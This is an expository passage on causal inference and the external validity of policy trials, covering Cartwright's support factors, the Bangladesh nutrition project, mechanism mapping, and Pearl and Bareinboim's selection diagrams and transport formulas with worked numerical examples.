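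A principle can be too abstract, though. Cartwright complains that the economist Gary Becker explains everything from crime to family life by saying that people maximise their utility, and then lets utility include whatever the case requires. Nothing could refute a principle used this way. Principle 3 is better, because someone can visit a village and ask who buys the food.

### How well the accepted explanation holds up

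White's assessment supports both parts of Cartwright's explanation. In the surveys, 32 per cent of women said they had shared their own food supplements, and many of the others said they ate no more than usual while pregnant. The evaluators also found sharing and substitution of the children's food. The World Bank's planning document mentioned mothers 35 times, and husbands and mothers-in-law once each. A companion study, the Bank's *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, describes the focus on mothers as a weak link in the causal chain.

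But the chain also broke in other places. Cartwright notes that a policy usually works through a series of steps, and that the outcome depends on every one of them. The World Bank evaluators' findings make it possible to follow most of the steps in Bangladesh:

| Step | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|
| Workers weigh the children | Workers weighed 88% of children regularly |
| Eligible children get extra food | About 70% of eligible children got none |
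| Mothers get advice | Over a third of mothers whose children got food said they had never discussed nutrition with a worker or at a meeting |
| People eat the food as an extra | 32% of women shared their own supplement |
| Women act on what they know | 94% knew they should avoid hard work in pregnancy, and 53% did so |

The percentages refer to different groups, so they shouldn't be multiplied together. But even if every family had saved the food for the child and every grandmother had followed the advice, the project would still have missed most of the children who qualified for food, partly because its workers struggled to read the growth charts. The evaluators tested ten workers on four charts, and none identified the chart of the child who was growing normally.

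An explanation of why the Tamil Nadu project succeeded and the Bangladeshi one did not must also identify faults that only the Bangladeshi project had. Loose entry rules are unlikely to be one of them. Over 40 per cent of the children in the Bangladeshi feeding programme were not malnourished, but Tamil Nadu's rules seem to have been loose too, since researchers calculated in 1992 that 37 per cent of a group of well-off American children would have qualified under them. Food sharing is more plausible, but Cartwright gives no figure for how often Indian families did it. Her explanation shows convincingly why the Bangladeshi project achieved little, but is less convincing about why the two countries' results differed.

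The evaluators concluded that the extra food did improve children's nutrition, especially among the most malnourished, though they rated the project's overall outcome "moderately unsatisfactory". Nutrition was improving across Bangladesh at the time, mainly because rising rice harvests made food cheaper, and the abstract of *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?* says the project played "a small role, if any" in that progress. In the evaluators' simulations, giving rice to families with children would have saved lives at a little over $2,000 each, half the project's cost per life.

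### Policies that disturb their own support

The Bangladesh project lacked conditions it needed from the start, but a policy can also remove a condition that it needs. California's rush to cut class sizes may have done this by lowering the quality of teaching. Cartwright and Stegenga treat good teaching as a support factor without which small classes can't be expected to raise reading scores.

The more common explanation for the flat scores is that small classes produced a real gain but worse teaching cancelled it, which puts the damage in the W of the trial equation. Cartwright and Stegenga put it in b, meaning that poor teaching prevented any gain. Both explanations fit the scores, but if California had gone back to large classes and kept its new teachers, scores would have dropped under the first and stayed about the same under the second. Either way, the planners could have foreseen the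 rush to hire teachers, and introducing small classes more slowly would have reduced it.

Laws that require cyclists to wear helmets may have a similar problem. Studies that compare injured and uninjured cyclists suggest that helmets prevent head injuries, but injury rates have not clearly fallen in places that made helmets compulsory. Confounding may explain part of the gap, since people who choose to wear helmets seem to ride more carefully. But there is also some evidence that drivers leave less room for cyclists in helmets, and that cyclists take more risks when wearing them. If so, a helmet law also changes other factors that affect the risk of injury.

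One action can start two causal chains with opposite effects. British social workers sometimes press fathers to attend parenting classes. A father who attends may learn to care for his child better. Cartwright suggests that in some communities he may also feel publicly humiliated by the pressure, become aggressive and take it out on the child. She presents this as a possibility that worries social workers, not as an established finding. If this does happen, good results among fathers who feel no humiliation would be weak evidence about the overall result among fathers who do.

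### Ways of searching

No known method guarantees finding every support factor, but some procedures are better than guessing. The most common is to write out a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how the policy should lead to the outcome. Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, recommend going through it one step at a time and asking what the step needs, what could stop it (a derailer), what could weaken it (a detractor) and what could guard against either (a safeguard).

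A tax on sugary drinks in Barbados shows how the support factors for a single step can depend on how the cause acts. In this step, shops raise their prices and customers buy fewer drinks. If this happens because the drinks cost more, customers have to notice the rise and mind it more than they enjoy the drink. But the government had also announced the tax as a health measure, so a higher price might work by reminding people that the drinks are bad for them. Customers then have to connect the price with the tax, remember the health warnings and care about their health. An earlier step had a detractor that would have been hard to guard against. Manufacturers found cheaper ways to make the drinks, so they did not need to raise prices as much.

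The criminologist Nick Tilley gives a longer example, which Cartwright and Stegenga quote. Police who encourage people to mark their belongings could reduce burglary by putting more burglars in prison, but Tilley lists nine things that must go right for this to happen. For example, burglars must fail to remove the marks, the police must trace the goods to their owner, the court must convict and the judge must choose prison. Marking could also work by frightening burglars off, which requires only three things: burglars must know that goods are likely to be marked, believe that this makes them more likely to be caught, and fear the penalty enough to stay away. Someone who works through both lists may well decide to spend less on tracing goods and more on posters warning burglars about the marking.

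People who work forwards like this tend to follow the story they already believe. A useful correction is to imagine that the policy has failed two years from now and write down the most likely reasons. In Bangladesh, a planner who did this might have asked where people would eat the food. The design assumed they would eat it at the feeding sessions, but at least half the women and a quarter of the children ate it at home, where it was easy to share.

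In *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*, Williams (2018) proposes looking for support factors by comparing the study and target settings, a method he calls mechanism mapping. The user writes out the theory of change from inputs to final outcomes, then lists the assumptions about context that each step depends on and the corresponding facts about the target. Where an assumption held in the study but fails in the target, the user should expect a different result and consider changing the policy.

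Such a map might have exposed the problem in his opening case. In 2015 Zimbabwe introduced a new combination of HIV drugs nationwide, based on several randomised trials and a World Health Organization recommendation. Patients soon began abandoning it in large numbers. One of the drugs, efavirenz, can cause hallucinations and suicidal thoughts in people with a particular genetic variant, which is rare worldwide but common in Zimbabwe. On a mechanism map, one step would be that patients keep taking the drugs, and the assumption beside it would be that few of them suffer severe side effects. The third column would hold facts that Zimbabwean scientists had published in 2008.

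Mechanism mapping predicts only the direction in which the effect will change, and sometimes it can't predict even that, because some differences may favour the policy while others count against it. It also depends on the judgement of people who may want the policy to go ahead, although Williams argues that writing the assumptions down makes bias easier to spot. The more a user adapts the policy in response to the map, the less evidence the original trial provides about it. Williams concludes that the right amount of adaptation depends on how strong the evidence from elsewhere is and how much the user knows about the target. A user who knows little about the target has more reason to copy the original closely.

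All these procedures need facts about the target, and in the cases here somebody already had them. White learned about the mother-in-law factor by reading anthropologists. The World Bank itself had concluded in a 1985 study of Bangladesh that malnutrition there was essentially a problem of poverty and rural employment, which gave little reason to centre a project on advice. British aid officials asked for a better understanding of the problem before anyone designed a large project. Save the Children later accused the Bank of taking a "blueprint approach", and White thought there were good reasons to agree. The right warning is easier to pick out afterwards, because planners hear many objections and case studies rarely cover the ones that turned out not to matter.

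### Whether the list ever ends

A sceptic can object that the search has no natural end. For a price rise to reduce sales, customers must notice it, which requires that they can read the label, which requires that the shop has lights, and so on. Cartwright and Stegenga accept that any list of causes will almost always be incomplete, so if premise 3 required a complete list, we could almost never establish it.

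Cartwright and colleagues propose a stopping rule, which they call plausible changeability. A condition belongs on the list if it might plausibly change in a way that helps or frustrates the policy. The user can leave out a condition that is very unlikely to change, as long as the background allows the step to happen. The list therefore includes customers' memory of the health warnings but not the shop's lights.

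Treating stable conditions as background is sensible for a policy that already works where it is. It is less helpful for someone importing a policy, who does not yet know whether conditions in the target allow each step. The authority of mothers-in-law in rural Bangladesh was not about to change, so a planner could easily have overlooked it. An importer should therefore also ask whether a condition is likely to differ between the study and the target, even if it is stable in both. Comparative process tracing, a method from the philosopher Daniel Steel, concentrates on such differences. The importer can ignore air to breathe, which is stable and present in both settings, but should still consider the authority of mothers-in-law, which is likely to differ.

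The search will still miss some support factors, and how much further to look depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Cartwright and Stegenga ask the reader to choose between two policies. One has excellent trial evidence, but nobody knows much about what it needs to work. The other has weaker trial evidence but a reasonably well-supported theory of what it needs, and those things are already in place or cheap to provide. They think sensible people will sometimes choose the second, and be right to. Because even a careful search can miss something, they also advise against large changes that are difficult to reverse.

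## Drawing the differences between settings and testing whether the effect transports

A careful search gives the user a list of conditions and some idea of which ones differ between the study and the target. With this list, mechanism mapping can at best predict whether the effect will be larger or smaller in the target. *External Validity: From do-calculus to Transportability across Populations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) describes how to use selection diagrams to calculate the effect in the target when the available information allows it.

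Pearl and Bareinboim complain that most writing about external validity consists of "threats", meaning explanations of what could go wrong, and rarely states assumptions that would justify exporting a claim. They think researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" partly because warning of threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

In the basic problem, researchers have run a randomised trial in the study population. In the target population, they can observe treatments and outcomes but cannot experiment. P denotes a probability in the study population and P∗ one in the target. The goal is to find P∗(y | do(x)), the probability of outcome y in the target if everyone there received treatment x. This quantity is transportable if the diagram and the data from both populations leave only one possible value for it.

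The method has four steps:

1. Draw a causal diagram that holds in both settings.
2. Add a selection node pointing at every variable whose mechanism or background causes may differ between them.
3. Look for a set of variables that, held fixed along with the treatment, makes the outcome independent of the selection nodes.
4. Use that set to write a transport formula, which computes the effect in the target from the trial results and observations made in the target.

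### Marking the differences

Every variable in a causal diagram has a mechanism, a function that determines its value. The function's inputs are the variables with arrows into that variable, plus background causes that the diagram leaves out. When two variables share a hidden background cause, a dashed arc joins them. In the job training example, a dashed arc would join training and earnings if nobody had measured drive.

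To place the selection nodes, the user takes each variable in turn and asks whether its function, or the distribution of its background causes, might differ between the study and the target. If so, the user draws a square node, S, with an arrow to that variable. The node acts as a switch with one position for each population. Writing s∗ for the target's position gives

P∗(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s∗)

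The two populations are now two states of a single system, so the ordinary rules for causal diagrams apply to the differences between them.

A suspicion that a variable's mechanism differs between the two settings is enough reason to add a selection node. Leaving the node out needs more justification, because it assumes that the mechanism is the same in both. A user can put a node on every variable, but then the trial provides no information about the target, and any estimate has to come from the target's own data.

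In the basic version of the method, the two settings must also share the same arrows in the causal diagram. A mechanism can work differently in the target, but it must have the same inputs. Pearl and Bareinboim can relax this requirement in some cases, but not when a cause in one setting is an effect in the other.

### Reading independence from a diagram

Step 3 requires a way to tell from the arrows alone whether two variables are independent. Pearl's criterion for this, d-separation, is based on the paths between the variables. A path is any chain of arrows that links them, whichever way the arrows point.

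Barometer readings are correlated with storms only because air pressure affects both. Holding air pressure fixed blocks the path between them, so among days with the same pressure, the reading doesn't help predict a storm. Holding the middle variable of a chain fixed also blocks the path. If an infection makes people sweat only by giving them a fever, then among people with the same temperature, infection and sweating are unrelated.

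A variable where two arrowheads meet is a collider, and it behaves in the opposite way. Information about this common effect can link causes that were independent. For example, the results of two fair coin tosses are independent. But suppose someone who has seen both coins truthfully answers yes when asked whether at least one is tails. If the first coin turns out to be heads, the second must be tails.

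The definition covers all of these patterns. A set of variables Z blocks a path if either

- the path passes through a member of Z that is not a collider on that path, or
- the path contains a collider that is outside Z and has no descendant in Z.

A descendant of a variable is anything that variable affects, directly or through other variables. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in any population the diagram describes.

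### The basic theorem

The test for transport uses an altered diagram with no arrows into the treatment, X, as in a randomised trial. A set Z is S-admissible if Z and X together d-separate the outcome from every selection node in this altered diagram.

Pearl and Bareinboim's basic theorem is that if Z is S-admissible, the effect of the treatment among people with the same value of Z is the same in both populations. The proof needs one rule from Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Rule 1 allows the user to drop an observation w:

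P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), z)

provided that X and Z d-separate the outcome from W in the altered diagram. Put the selection nodes in the place of W, and the proof takes two lines:

P∗(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z, s∗)
 = P(y | do(x), z)

The first line is what the selection nodes mean. The second is Rule 1, which applies because Z is S-admissible.

The user usually wants the average effect over the whole target. If everything in Z was settled before treatment, averaging over its values gives

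P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P∗(y | do(x), z) · P∗(z | do(x))
 = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P∗(z)

where Σ_z means adding up over all the values of z. The second line uses the theorem, and also the fact that a treatment cannot change what was already settled. The first factor in it comes from the trial and the second from a survey of the target, so nobody has to experiment in the target. To get an effect, the user computes this for X = 1 and for X = 0 and subtracts.

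### An older city

Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the method with a trial in Los Angeles and a user in New York, where people are older on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.10 in the young and 0.30 in the old. A quarter of the people in Los Angeles are old, so the average effect there is

0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.15

In the diagram, age has an arrow to recovery and another to treatment, because older people seek treatment more often. The only selection node points at age. After the user deletes the arrow into treatment, one path remains from the selection node to the outcome, S → age → recovery. Age is not a collider on this path, so holding it fixed blocks the path, and age is S-admissible. If 60 per cent of New Yorkers are old, the effect there is

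0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.22

Demographers have adjusted for age in this way for about a century and call it standardisation. The diagram shows when the adjustment is correct, which requires that no selection node points at recovery. If New York's hospitals made the treatment work better at every age, for instance, 0.22 would be wrong. An unmeasured trait that affects both who seeks treatment and who recovers isn't a problem, because the trial in Los Angeles removed its influence on treatment.

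### A proxy for age

Now suppose that nobody recorded age in either city, but both recorded how well people speak the local language. Language skill affects neither treatment nor recovery. It is related to them only because older people have had longer to acquire it. In Los Angeles, half the people are highly skilled, and 40 per cent of those are old, against 10 per cent of the less skilled. The effect is therefore

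highly skilled: 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.18
less skilled: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.12

These average to 0.15, as they should. Skill is an effect modifier, but only as a sign of age.

In New York, 90 per cent of people are highly skilled. Suppose the age mix is the same in both cities, and New Yorkers simply learn the language earlier. Age determines how people respond, so the average effect in New York is still 0.15. Reweighting the two effects by skill, as before, would give the wrong answer: 0.90 × 0.18 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.174.

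The diagram shows why adjusting for skill is an error. The selection node now points at skill, because the cities differ in how skill depends on age. The only path from it to the outcome is S → skill ← age → recovery, where skill is a collider. If the user does not adjust for skill, the collider blocks the path, so the empty set is S-admissible and the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. Holding skill fixed opens the path, just as the answer about the coins linked the two tosses. A highly skilled New Yorker is likely to be younger than a highly skilled Angeleno and will respond differently. For instance, if 90 per cent of both young and old New Yorkers are highly skilled, a quarter of the people at each skill level are old, and the effect is 0.15 at both levels.

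Adjusting for more variables can therefore make a prediction worse. This mistake is common because analysts often look for variables across which the effect differs in the trial and reweight by them.

The difference in language skill could also come from a difference in age between the cities. Suppose that 64 per cent of New Yorkers are highly skilled, and that skill depends on age exactly as it does in Los Angeles, where 80 per cent of the old and 40 per cent of the young are highly skilled. Then 60 per cent of New Yorkers must be old, since 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.64, and the true effect is 0.22. If the same 64 per cent resulted from earlier learning instead, the effect would be 0.15. Reweighting by skill gives about 0.158, which is wrong in both cases.

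Someone who knows only the share of highly skilled people cannot tell which of these is true. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the first diagram, in which the recorded variable affects recovery, could also produce any joint distribution of treatment, outcome and skill that the proxy diagram can produce. The two diagrams require different formulas, so the user cannot choose the right one from statistics alone and has to know or assume why the cities differ.

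### A marker between treatment and outcome

In the third case, the recorded variable is something the treatment changes. Suppose the treatment is a drug that helps people to avoid heart disease, partly by lowering their cholesterol. A long trial in Los Angeles finds that 80 per cent of treated people with low cholesterol avoid the disease, compared with 30 per cent of treated people with high cholesterol. The drug brings cholesterol down in Los Angeles, where 70 per cent of the treated have low cholesterol. So the chance of avoiding the disease under treatment is

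0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.65

New Yorkers respond less to the drug, and only 40 per cent of those who take it have low cholesterol. The selection node points at cholesterol. The path S → cholesterol → disease runs through cholesterol, which is not a collider on it, so holding cholesterol fixed blocks this path. Holding the treatment fixed blocks the other one, S → cholesterol ← drug → disease. Cholesterol is S-admissible, but the drug affects it, so the weights must be the shares that would result from treating everyone, P∗(z | do(x)). If nothing else affects both who takes the drug and their cholesterol, the user can observe these shares among New Yorkers who already take it:

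P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P∗(z | x)
 = 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.50

These are the chances of avoiding the disease with the drug, and the drug's effect also depends on the chance of avoiding it without the drug. If that chance is 0.30 in both cities, the effect falls from 0.35 in Los Angeles to 0.20 in New York.

The formula from the first case would be wrong here, because its weights come from the whole population. If a tenth of New Yorkers take the drug now and 20 per cent of the others have low cholesterol, then 22 per cent of all New Yorkers have low cholesterol. Using that share as the weight gives 0.41 instead of 0.50.

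The same problem can arise when the target is the city where the original trial was run, a few years later. Pearl and Bareinboim describe researchers who find that a marker such as cholesterol predicts the outcome of a trial and start using it in place of the outcome, which takes longer to measure. Companies then start selling other products that change the marker, and the old relationship between treatment and marker no longer holds.

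This case assumes a diagram that real markers may not fit. Exercise, for example, could affect both cholesterol and heart disease. Cholesterol would then be a collider on the path S → cholesterol ← exercise → disease, and holding cholesterol fixed would open that path. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) prove in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* that no formula can recover the effect if exercise is unmeasured and a hidden cause also links treatment and outcome.

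### Results that need no adjustment, and targets that need no trial

Two special cases help solve harder ones. An effect is directly transportable if it has the same value in both populations, as in the language example. It is also directly transportable if the only selection node points at the treatment. New Yorkers may take the drug far more often than Angelenos, and for different reasons, but the user can ignore these differences because the test deletes every arrow into treatment, including the one from that selection node.

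An effect is trivially transportable if observational data from the target are enough to determine it. The simplest example has an arrow from treatment to outcome, no confounding, and a selection node on the outcome. The outcome may respond quite differently to treatment in the target, but P∗(y | do(x)) = P∗(y | x), so comparing treated and untreated people there gives the effect without any data from the trial.

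### Working back towards the treatment

The cholesterol case combined the two. The effect of the drug on disease at a given cholesterol level was directly transportable, and the effect of the drug on cholesterol was trivially transportable. Pearl and Bareinboim turn this into a general procedure. The effect of X on the outcome is transportable if any one of these conditions holds:

1. It is trivially transportable.
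2. Some set Z is S-admissible, and the effect of X on Z is transportable. Z may include variables that X affects.
3. Some set W that X affects d-separates X from the outcome in the original diagram, and the effect of X on W is transportable.

Conditions 2 and 3 replace a question about transport with the same question about a variable closer to the treatment. The diagram is finite and has no loops, so the user eventually reaches a variable for which the answer is known.

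Suppose the drug lowers cholesterol by suppressing an enzyme, and people with an inherited tendency for that enzyme to be overactive are more likely to take the drug. Cholesterol among New Yorkers who take the drug is then a poor estimate of what cholesterol would be if everyone took it. Cholesterol is still S-admissible, so the user can start with condition 2 and ask whether the drug's effect on cholesterol is transportable.

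Condition 3 answers that question. If both the drug and the inherited tendency affect cholesterol only through the enzyme, then enzyme activity d-separates the drug from cholesterol. What remains is the effect of the drug on the enzyme. No selection node affects the enzyme, so this effect is the same in both cities. The result is

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · Σ_w P(w | do(x)) · P∗(z | w)

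Suppose the Los Angeles trial shows that the drug suppresses the enzyme in 80 per cent of people. In New York, 45 per cent of people with a suppressed enzyme have low cholesterol, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. If everyone in New York took the drug, the share with low cholesterol would be 0.80 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.40, and the chance of avoiding heart disease would again be 0.50.

Researchers can also use the formula to decide what to measure. In New York, they need to survey enzyme activity and cholesterol, but they don't have to record who takes the drug or who develops heart disease. In a larger example with two selection nodes, Pearl and Bareinboim's formula omits two of the variables, so nobody has to measure them in either place. Their three conditions don't cover some transportable effects, but a later algorithm identifies those too.

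### An effect that no formula can transport

Sometimes the available information is not enough to determine the effect in the target. Researchers can prove this by finding two models that fit the diagram and give the same results for everything that could be learned in the study and observed in the target, but give different effects in the target. No formula that uses only this information could be right for both models.

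The smallest diagram for which this happens has an arrow from treatment to outcome, a hidden cause of both, and a selection node on the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl prove this, and a simplified version of their proof needs only one hidden trait, U, which half the people have. People take the treatment, X, exactly when they have the trait, so X = U. In the study population, the outcome is Y = X xor U, which is 1 if X and U differ and 0 if they are the same.

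The selection node allows the outcome to follow a different rule in the target. In target A, the rule is the same as in the study. In target B, Y is always 0. In target C, Y is 1 only for treated people who lack the trait. The table gives the value of Y for every combination:

| Trait (U) | Treatment (X) | How it comes about | Study | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
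| 0 | 0 | People's own choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | People's own choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Intervention only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Intervention only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An observer in any of the three targets sees only the first two rows, which show that half the people take the treatment and nobody has the outcome. The trial result is also the same in all three models, because they share the study column.

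If we set X to 1 for everyone in the target, the second and third rows each apply to half the people, because half have the trait. The probability that Y = 1 is then 1/2 in target A and 0 in target B. The data are identical but the answers differ, so P∗(y | do(x)) is not transportable.

In A and B, the treatment has no average effect, since the probability that Y is 1 is the same whether X is set to 0 or 1 (1/2 in A and 0 in B). Target C shows that the average effect isn't transportable either. In C, the probability is 1/2 when X is set to 1 and 0 when X is set to 0, so the treatment raises it by 1/2. In a mirror image of C, where Y is 1 only for untreated people who have the trait, the treatment would lower it by 1/2, so the data don't determine even the direction of the effect.

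The failure requires both the hidden cause and the selection node on the outcome. The user could compare treated and untreated people in the target if there were no hidden cause, or apply the trial result directly if there were no selection node. When both are present, data from the target cannot show what happens to people who receive a treatment they would not have chosen. The trial shows this only for a population that may respond differently, so a larger trial would not help.

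The proof places no restriction on how the outcome depends on its causes. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a worst-case analysis and note that a user who can rule out some interactions may be able to transport more. For example, if the treatment adds the same amount to the outcome everywhere and the cities differ only in other causes of the outcome, the average effect carries over even with a selection node on the outcome, though the diagram cannot establish that the amount is the same everywhere.

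### Who supplies the assumptions

The step from 0.15 to 0.22 in the first New York case depends on there being no arrow from a selection node to recovery. Deaton and Cartwright objected to relying on such assumptions in the article on trials that started their exchange with Pearl. They accepted the theorems but argued that the method requires users to begin with a complete and correct account of the causal structure, a requirement that trials exist to avoid.

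Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, replies that the new situation is more manageable. Randomisation deals with the reasons people take a treatment, which researchers may know nothing about, while selection diagrams deal with the differences between populations, which they may know a lot about. In his example, the people who run a trial partly control recruitment, so they can often defend an assumption about how participants differ from other patients, even if they have no idea why patients choose the treatment.

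As Pearl says, the user does not need a complete account of the differences, because whole classes of them drop out, including every difference in who takes the treatment. But recruitment is a favourable example. The planners who copied the Tamil Nadu nutrition project in Bangladesh could not control how families there shared food. In a diagram of that project, supplied food affects how much a child eats, which affects the child's nutrition. A planner who suspected that families might share the food differently would have put a selection node on the child's eating. The cholesterol formula would then have shown the planner what to measure, which was how much more the children in Bangladesh ate when someone supplied food. A planner who had never thought of sharing would have left the node out and concluded, using the same method, that the Indian result could be exported unchanged.

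In *Reflections on RCTs*, Deaton and Cartwright (2018) are happy to recommend Pearl and Bareinboim's method, with caveats. It excludes simultaneous causation, in which variables such as supply, demand and price determine one another, although economists deal with this all the time. Their main caveat is that the user must know not only some of the differences between the settings but also that the other relevant facts are similar, including facts about other causes, intermediate steps and moderators. On this point they quote Pearl and Bareinboim's own statement of what a missing selection node assumes.

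Pearl and Bareinboim had already conceded much of this. They write that the knowledge behind a selection diagram is "admittedly, more demanding" than what each population's causal diagram requires, and that an analyst may have only part of it. They defend the method as a way to find out what an analyst must know to export a causal claim. Bareinboim and Pearl also compare omitting a selection node to omitting an arrow from an ordinary causal diagram, an equally strong claim that anyone drawing causal conclusions from observational data already has to make.

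Data can test some of these claims. If a diagram has no selection node on cholesterol and no hidden causes of it, people with the same values of its direct causes should have similar cholesterol in both cities, and a survey can check whether they do. But when there is a hidden cause, matching data cannot justify leaving out a selection node. In the coin example, the observations are identical in the study and in target B, but the outcome follows different rules. A user who took the match as evidence of a shared mechanism would predict 1/2 in the target, where the correct answer is 0.

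A closely related difficulty is that the user can never be sure of having measured every background factor that differs between the settings. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger calls this the problem of unknown unknowns. *Causal Inference Across Populations* (Weinberger 2015) builds on Pearl and Bareinboim's work but argues that it captures only one type of extrapolation. In a selection diagram, an unknown factor that changes how people respond to the treatment amounts to a selection node on the outcome. A cautious user who adds this node will often get the diagram for which transport is impossible.

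Pearl also replies that nobody can dismiss the method by calling its assumptions too strong. He cites a proof that the theory is complete, meaning roughly that if an effect cannot be derived from a set of assumptions using the theory, no other method can derive it from them either. Any other way of reaching the same conclusion must therefore make each assumption the theory requires or replace it with another. This is a good answer to someone who hopes to export the result by a less demanding method, but it does not help a user who has no good reason to believe a required assumption, since it could still be false.

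As Deaton and Cartwright point out, the theorems identify which facts must hold for a prediction to follow, whereas their own question is what would justify believing those facts. The two sides mainly disagree about how often researchers know enough to leave out a selection node, which will vary by subject. It is easier to defend the claim that a drug acts on an enzyme in the same way in two cities than the claim that families in two countries will use a bag of food in the same way. The first thing to check in a published selection diagram is therefore whether it has a selection node on the outcome and, if not, what evidence the researchers give for leaving it out.

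## What to do when the basic criterion says the effect does not transport

An effect can still be transportable when none of the three conditions above holds. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that their later algorithm, sID, is complete, meaning that it finds every transportable effect. The user can therefore conclude that more data or stronger assumptions are needed only if sID also fails to transport the effect.

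The algorithm removes the treatment from the diagram and sorts the remaining variables into clusters. Two variables belong to the same cluster if they share a hidden cause or if a chain of hidden causes connects them. For each cluster, the algorithm checks whether the trial result applies unchanged, which requires that no selection node points into the cluster. If one does, it checks whether observations from the target are enough. In the example where a drug lowers cholesterol by suppressing an enzyme, the enzyme, cholesterol and heart disease each form their own cluster. Using the trial for the enzyme and heart disease, and a survey of New York for cholesterol, gives the same formula as before.

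The clusters also show why no formula exists when exercise is unmeasured and another hidden cause affects both drug use and disease. Exercise joins cholesterol and disease into a single cluster. The trial can't supply this cluster because a selection node points at cholesterol, and New York's records can't because a hidden cause connects the cluster to the drug. Bareinboim and Pearl call a structure that blocks both routes an s-hedge, and they prove that an effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge for it.

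A "no" applies only to the effect the user asked about, and it does not mean that the treatment will fail in the target. For example, if no selection node points at the outcome, the effect of setting all of the outcome's direct causes at once is transportable, even when the treatment's overall effect is not.

It is unclear how often the harder formulas matter in practice. In *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016), Anders Huitfeldt and colleagues knew of no published example of a convincing argument that an effect was transportable only by adjusting for variables that the treatment affects. The cholesterol formulas adjust for such variables.

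### Experiments on something other than the treatment

When the criterion rules out transport, new experiments in the study population cannot help, whichever variable they manipulate, because the proof of completeness already allows for every possible experiment there. Useful experiments have to take place in the target or in a third population.

Even when researchers cannot assign the treatment in the target, they may be able to assign something that affects the treatment. Bareinboim and Pearl call this a surrogate experiment. Suppose a user wants to know how much lowering cholesterol would reduce heart disease in the target. Researchers cannot assign cholesterol levels, but they can assign diets. In this example, diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol, an inherited trait affects both appetite and cholesterol, and income affects both diet and heart disease.

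Comparing people who chose the same diet would be misleading, because diet is a collider between the inherited trait and income. If researchers assign diets at random, neither the trait nor income affects who eats what, so

P∗(y | do(x)) = P∗(y | x, do(z))

where x is the cholesterol level and z is the assigned diet. If 30 per cent of people with high cholesterol and 20 per cent of people with low cholesterol get heart disease on the same assigned diet, lowering cholesterol reduces the risk by 10 percentage points.

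This would not work if exercise also affected both cholesterol and heart disease, because assigning diets at random does not remove that connection. Researchers could still treat the assigned diet as an instrumental variable, a source of variation in cholesterol that is unrelated to the hidden causes. But Bareinboim and Pearl note that this method recovers only a local effect, which here is roughly the effect among people whose cholesterol responds to the diet.

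### Studies that succeed together

Two studies can sometimes determine an effect that neither could determine alone. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, give an example in which a drug affects survival only through a biological marker. Some hidden causes affect both who takes the drug and the marker, and others affect both who takes the drug and survival. In city A, the drug changes the marker as it does in the target, but the marker may affect survival differently. In city B, the marker affects survival as it does in the target, but the drug may change the marker differently.

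The solution is to take one step from each city:

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_A(z | do(x)) · P_B(y | do(z))

The first factor comes from a trial of the drug in A, and the second from an experiment in B that changes the marker itself. Suppose that the drug raises the share of people with a good marker from 30 to 80 per cent in A, and that 70 per cent of people with a good marker and 40 per cent of people with a bad one survive in B. Then survival in the target is

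with the drug: 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.64
without it: 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.49

The drug therefore raises survival in the target by 15 points. Averaging the overall results from the two cities could give a very different answer. If the marker makes little difference to survival in A, where survival is 50 per cent with a good marker and 40 per cent with a bad one, the drug raises survival there by only 5 points. If the drug barely changes the marker in B, raising the share with a good one from 30 to 40 per cent, it raises survival there by 3 points. The average is 4 points, about a quarter of the true effect in the target.

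Extra studies help only if their differences from the target are not all the same. If all the sources have the same selection diagram and the effect does not transport from one of them, combining them does not make it transportable, so a tenth trial in a city like A would not help. The method also needs an experiment that changes the marker without affecting survival in any other way, which may be hard to arrange. The formula fails if an unmeasured factor, such as exercise, affects both the marker and survival.

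### Bounds instead of a number

If no new experiment is possible, the existing data may still rule out some values of the effect. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) defines an effect as partially transportable if the diagram and data confine the probability of the outcome under treatment to an interval narrower than 0 to 1. It also gives an algorithm for finding such intervals.

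The simplest interval needs only observations from the target. If everyone there received the treatment, the people who already take it would have the outcomes we observe, while the rest could all have the outcome or all escape it. So

P∗(Y = 1, X = 1) ≤ P∗(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) ≤ P∗(Y = 1, X = 1) + P∗(X = 0)

In the example that proved transport impossible, half the people take the treatment and nobody has the outcome, so the interval runs from 0 to 1/2. Targets B and A lie at its two ends, so no method could narrow it without further assumptions.

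The interval can be narrow enough to be useful. If 90 per cent of people in the target already take a drug and 70 per cent of them recover, between 63 and 73 per cent would recover if everyone took it. But if half of the other 10 per cent recover, the recovery rate with nobody taking the drug could be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent. The drug's average effect is therefore between −32 and +68 percentage points. With this method, the interval for the average effect is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero. Assuming that the drug harms nobody raises the lower limit to zero, but these data cannot confirm that assumption.

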